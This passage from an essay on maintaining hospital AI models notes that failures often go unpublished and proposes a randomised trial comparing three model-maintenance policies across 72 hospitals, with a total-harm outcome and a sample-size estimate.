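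Failures also tend to stay private. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), people who work with hospital AI commonly described models that had stopped working for some group of patients. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, negative or inconclusive findings on AI devices are seldom published. Companies outside medicine have even less reason to publish theirs. The models in the literature may therefore be better maintained than most, or at least better documented.

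The largest gap is that none of the studies described here randomly assigned real sites to different ways of maintaining the same model, even though operators have to choose among them. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a hospital that updates its model often recovers quickly because of the updates or because it has better staff.

### A trial of maintenance policies

Such a trial could randomly assign 72 hospitals that use the same model to three policies, 24 to each. The first group would rely on complaints and the vendor's updates, as many hospitals do now. The second would retrain every six months. The third would label a random sample every week, switch to a fallback when the sample confirmed a problem, and then recalibrate or retrain. The researchers would have to randomise hospitals rather than patients, because a new version of the model affects every patient in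 the hospital. They would also fix every threshold, training window and fallback rule in advance, using only data from before the trial.

A separate team would measure the error the same way at every hospital, for instance by labelling 80 random cases a week at each. Over three years, that comes to about 900,000 labels, which would cost $1.5 million at the $1.67 per label assumed earlier for the retraining example, and considerably more if specialists had to review each case. The hospitals would not see these results unless the error passed a safety limit. A safety board would then step in, and this would count as a failure of the policy in the trial.

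The main outcome should be total harm. With M for missed cases, F for false alerts, and c₁ and c₂ for their costs, which the researchers set in advance, each hospital's total is

H = Σ (c₁M + c₂F)

over all weeks of the trial, divided by its number of patients. Staff hours and the cost of retraining would go into a separate total. H includes the damage from unnecessary updates in quiet months, which a study that looks only at shocks would miss.

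Time to recovery is the natural second outcome. It could run from the week the error first exceeds a set tolerance to the start of the first four consecutive weeks below it. Used alone, it could mislead, because if a good policy stops small shifts from becoming harmful, its average recovery time includes only the worst shifts and looks slow. Total harm avoids this problem because it covers every hospital, with or without a shock.

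Nobody can schedule a pandemic, but smaller shocks happen all the time. Hospitals replace their record systems, introduce new laboratory tests and change their treatment guidelines. Suppose each hospital has one harmful shift every two years. In three years, each policy would face about 36. Recovery times vary widely, and if their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a policy that halves them takes about

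n = 15.7 / (ln 2)² ≈ 33

independent shifts per policy, for an 80% chance of success and a 5% chance of a false positive. The trial would be just large enough, provided that shifts at the same hospital are not too similar. Rare harms such as deaths would need far more data.

A trial on this scale is possible. Luis and colleagues point to LungIMPACT, a randomised trial that covered more than 90,000 chest X-rays at several NHS sites and tested whether AI that sorts them by urgency improved patients' route to diagnosis. A maintenance trial would need the same cooperation for longer, and the vendor would have to agree to let hospitals run different versions of its model. The researchers would have to register the trial in advance and publish the results from every site, including those that dropped out.
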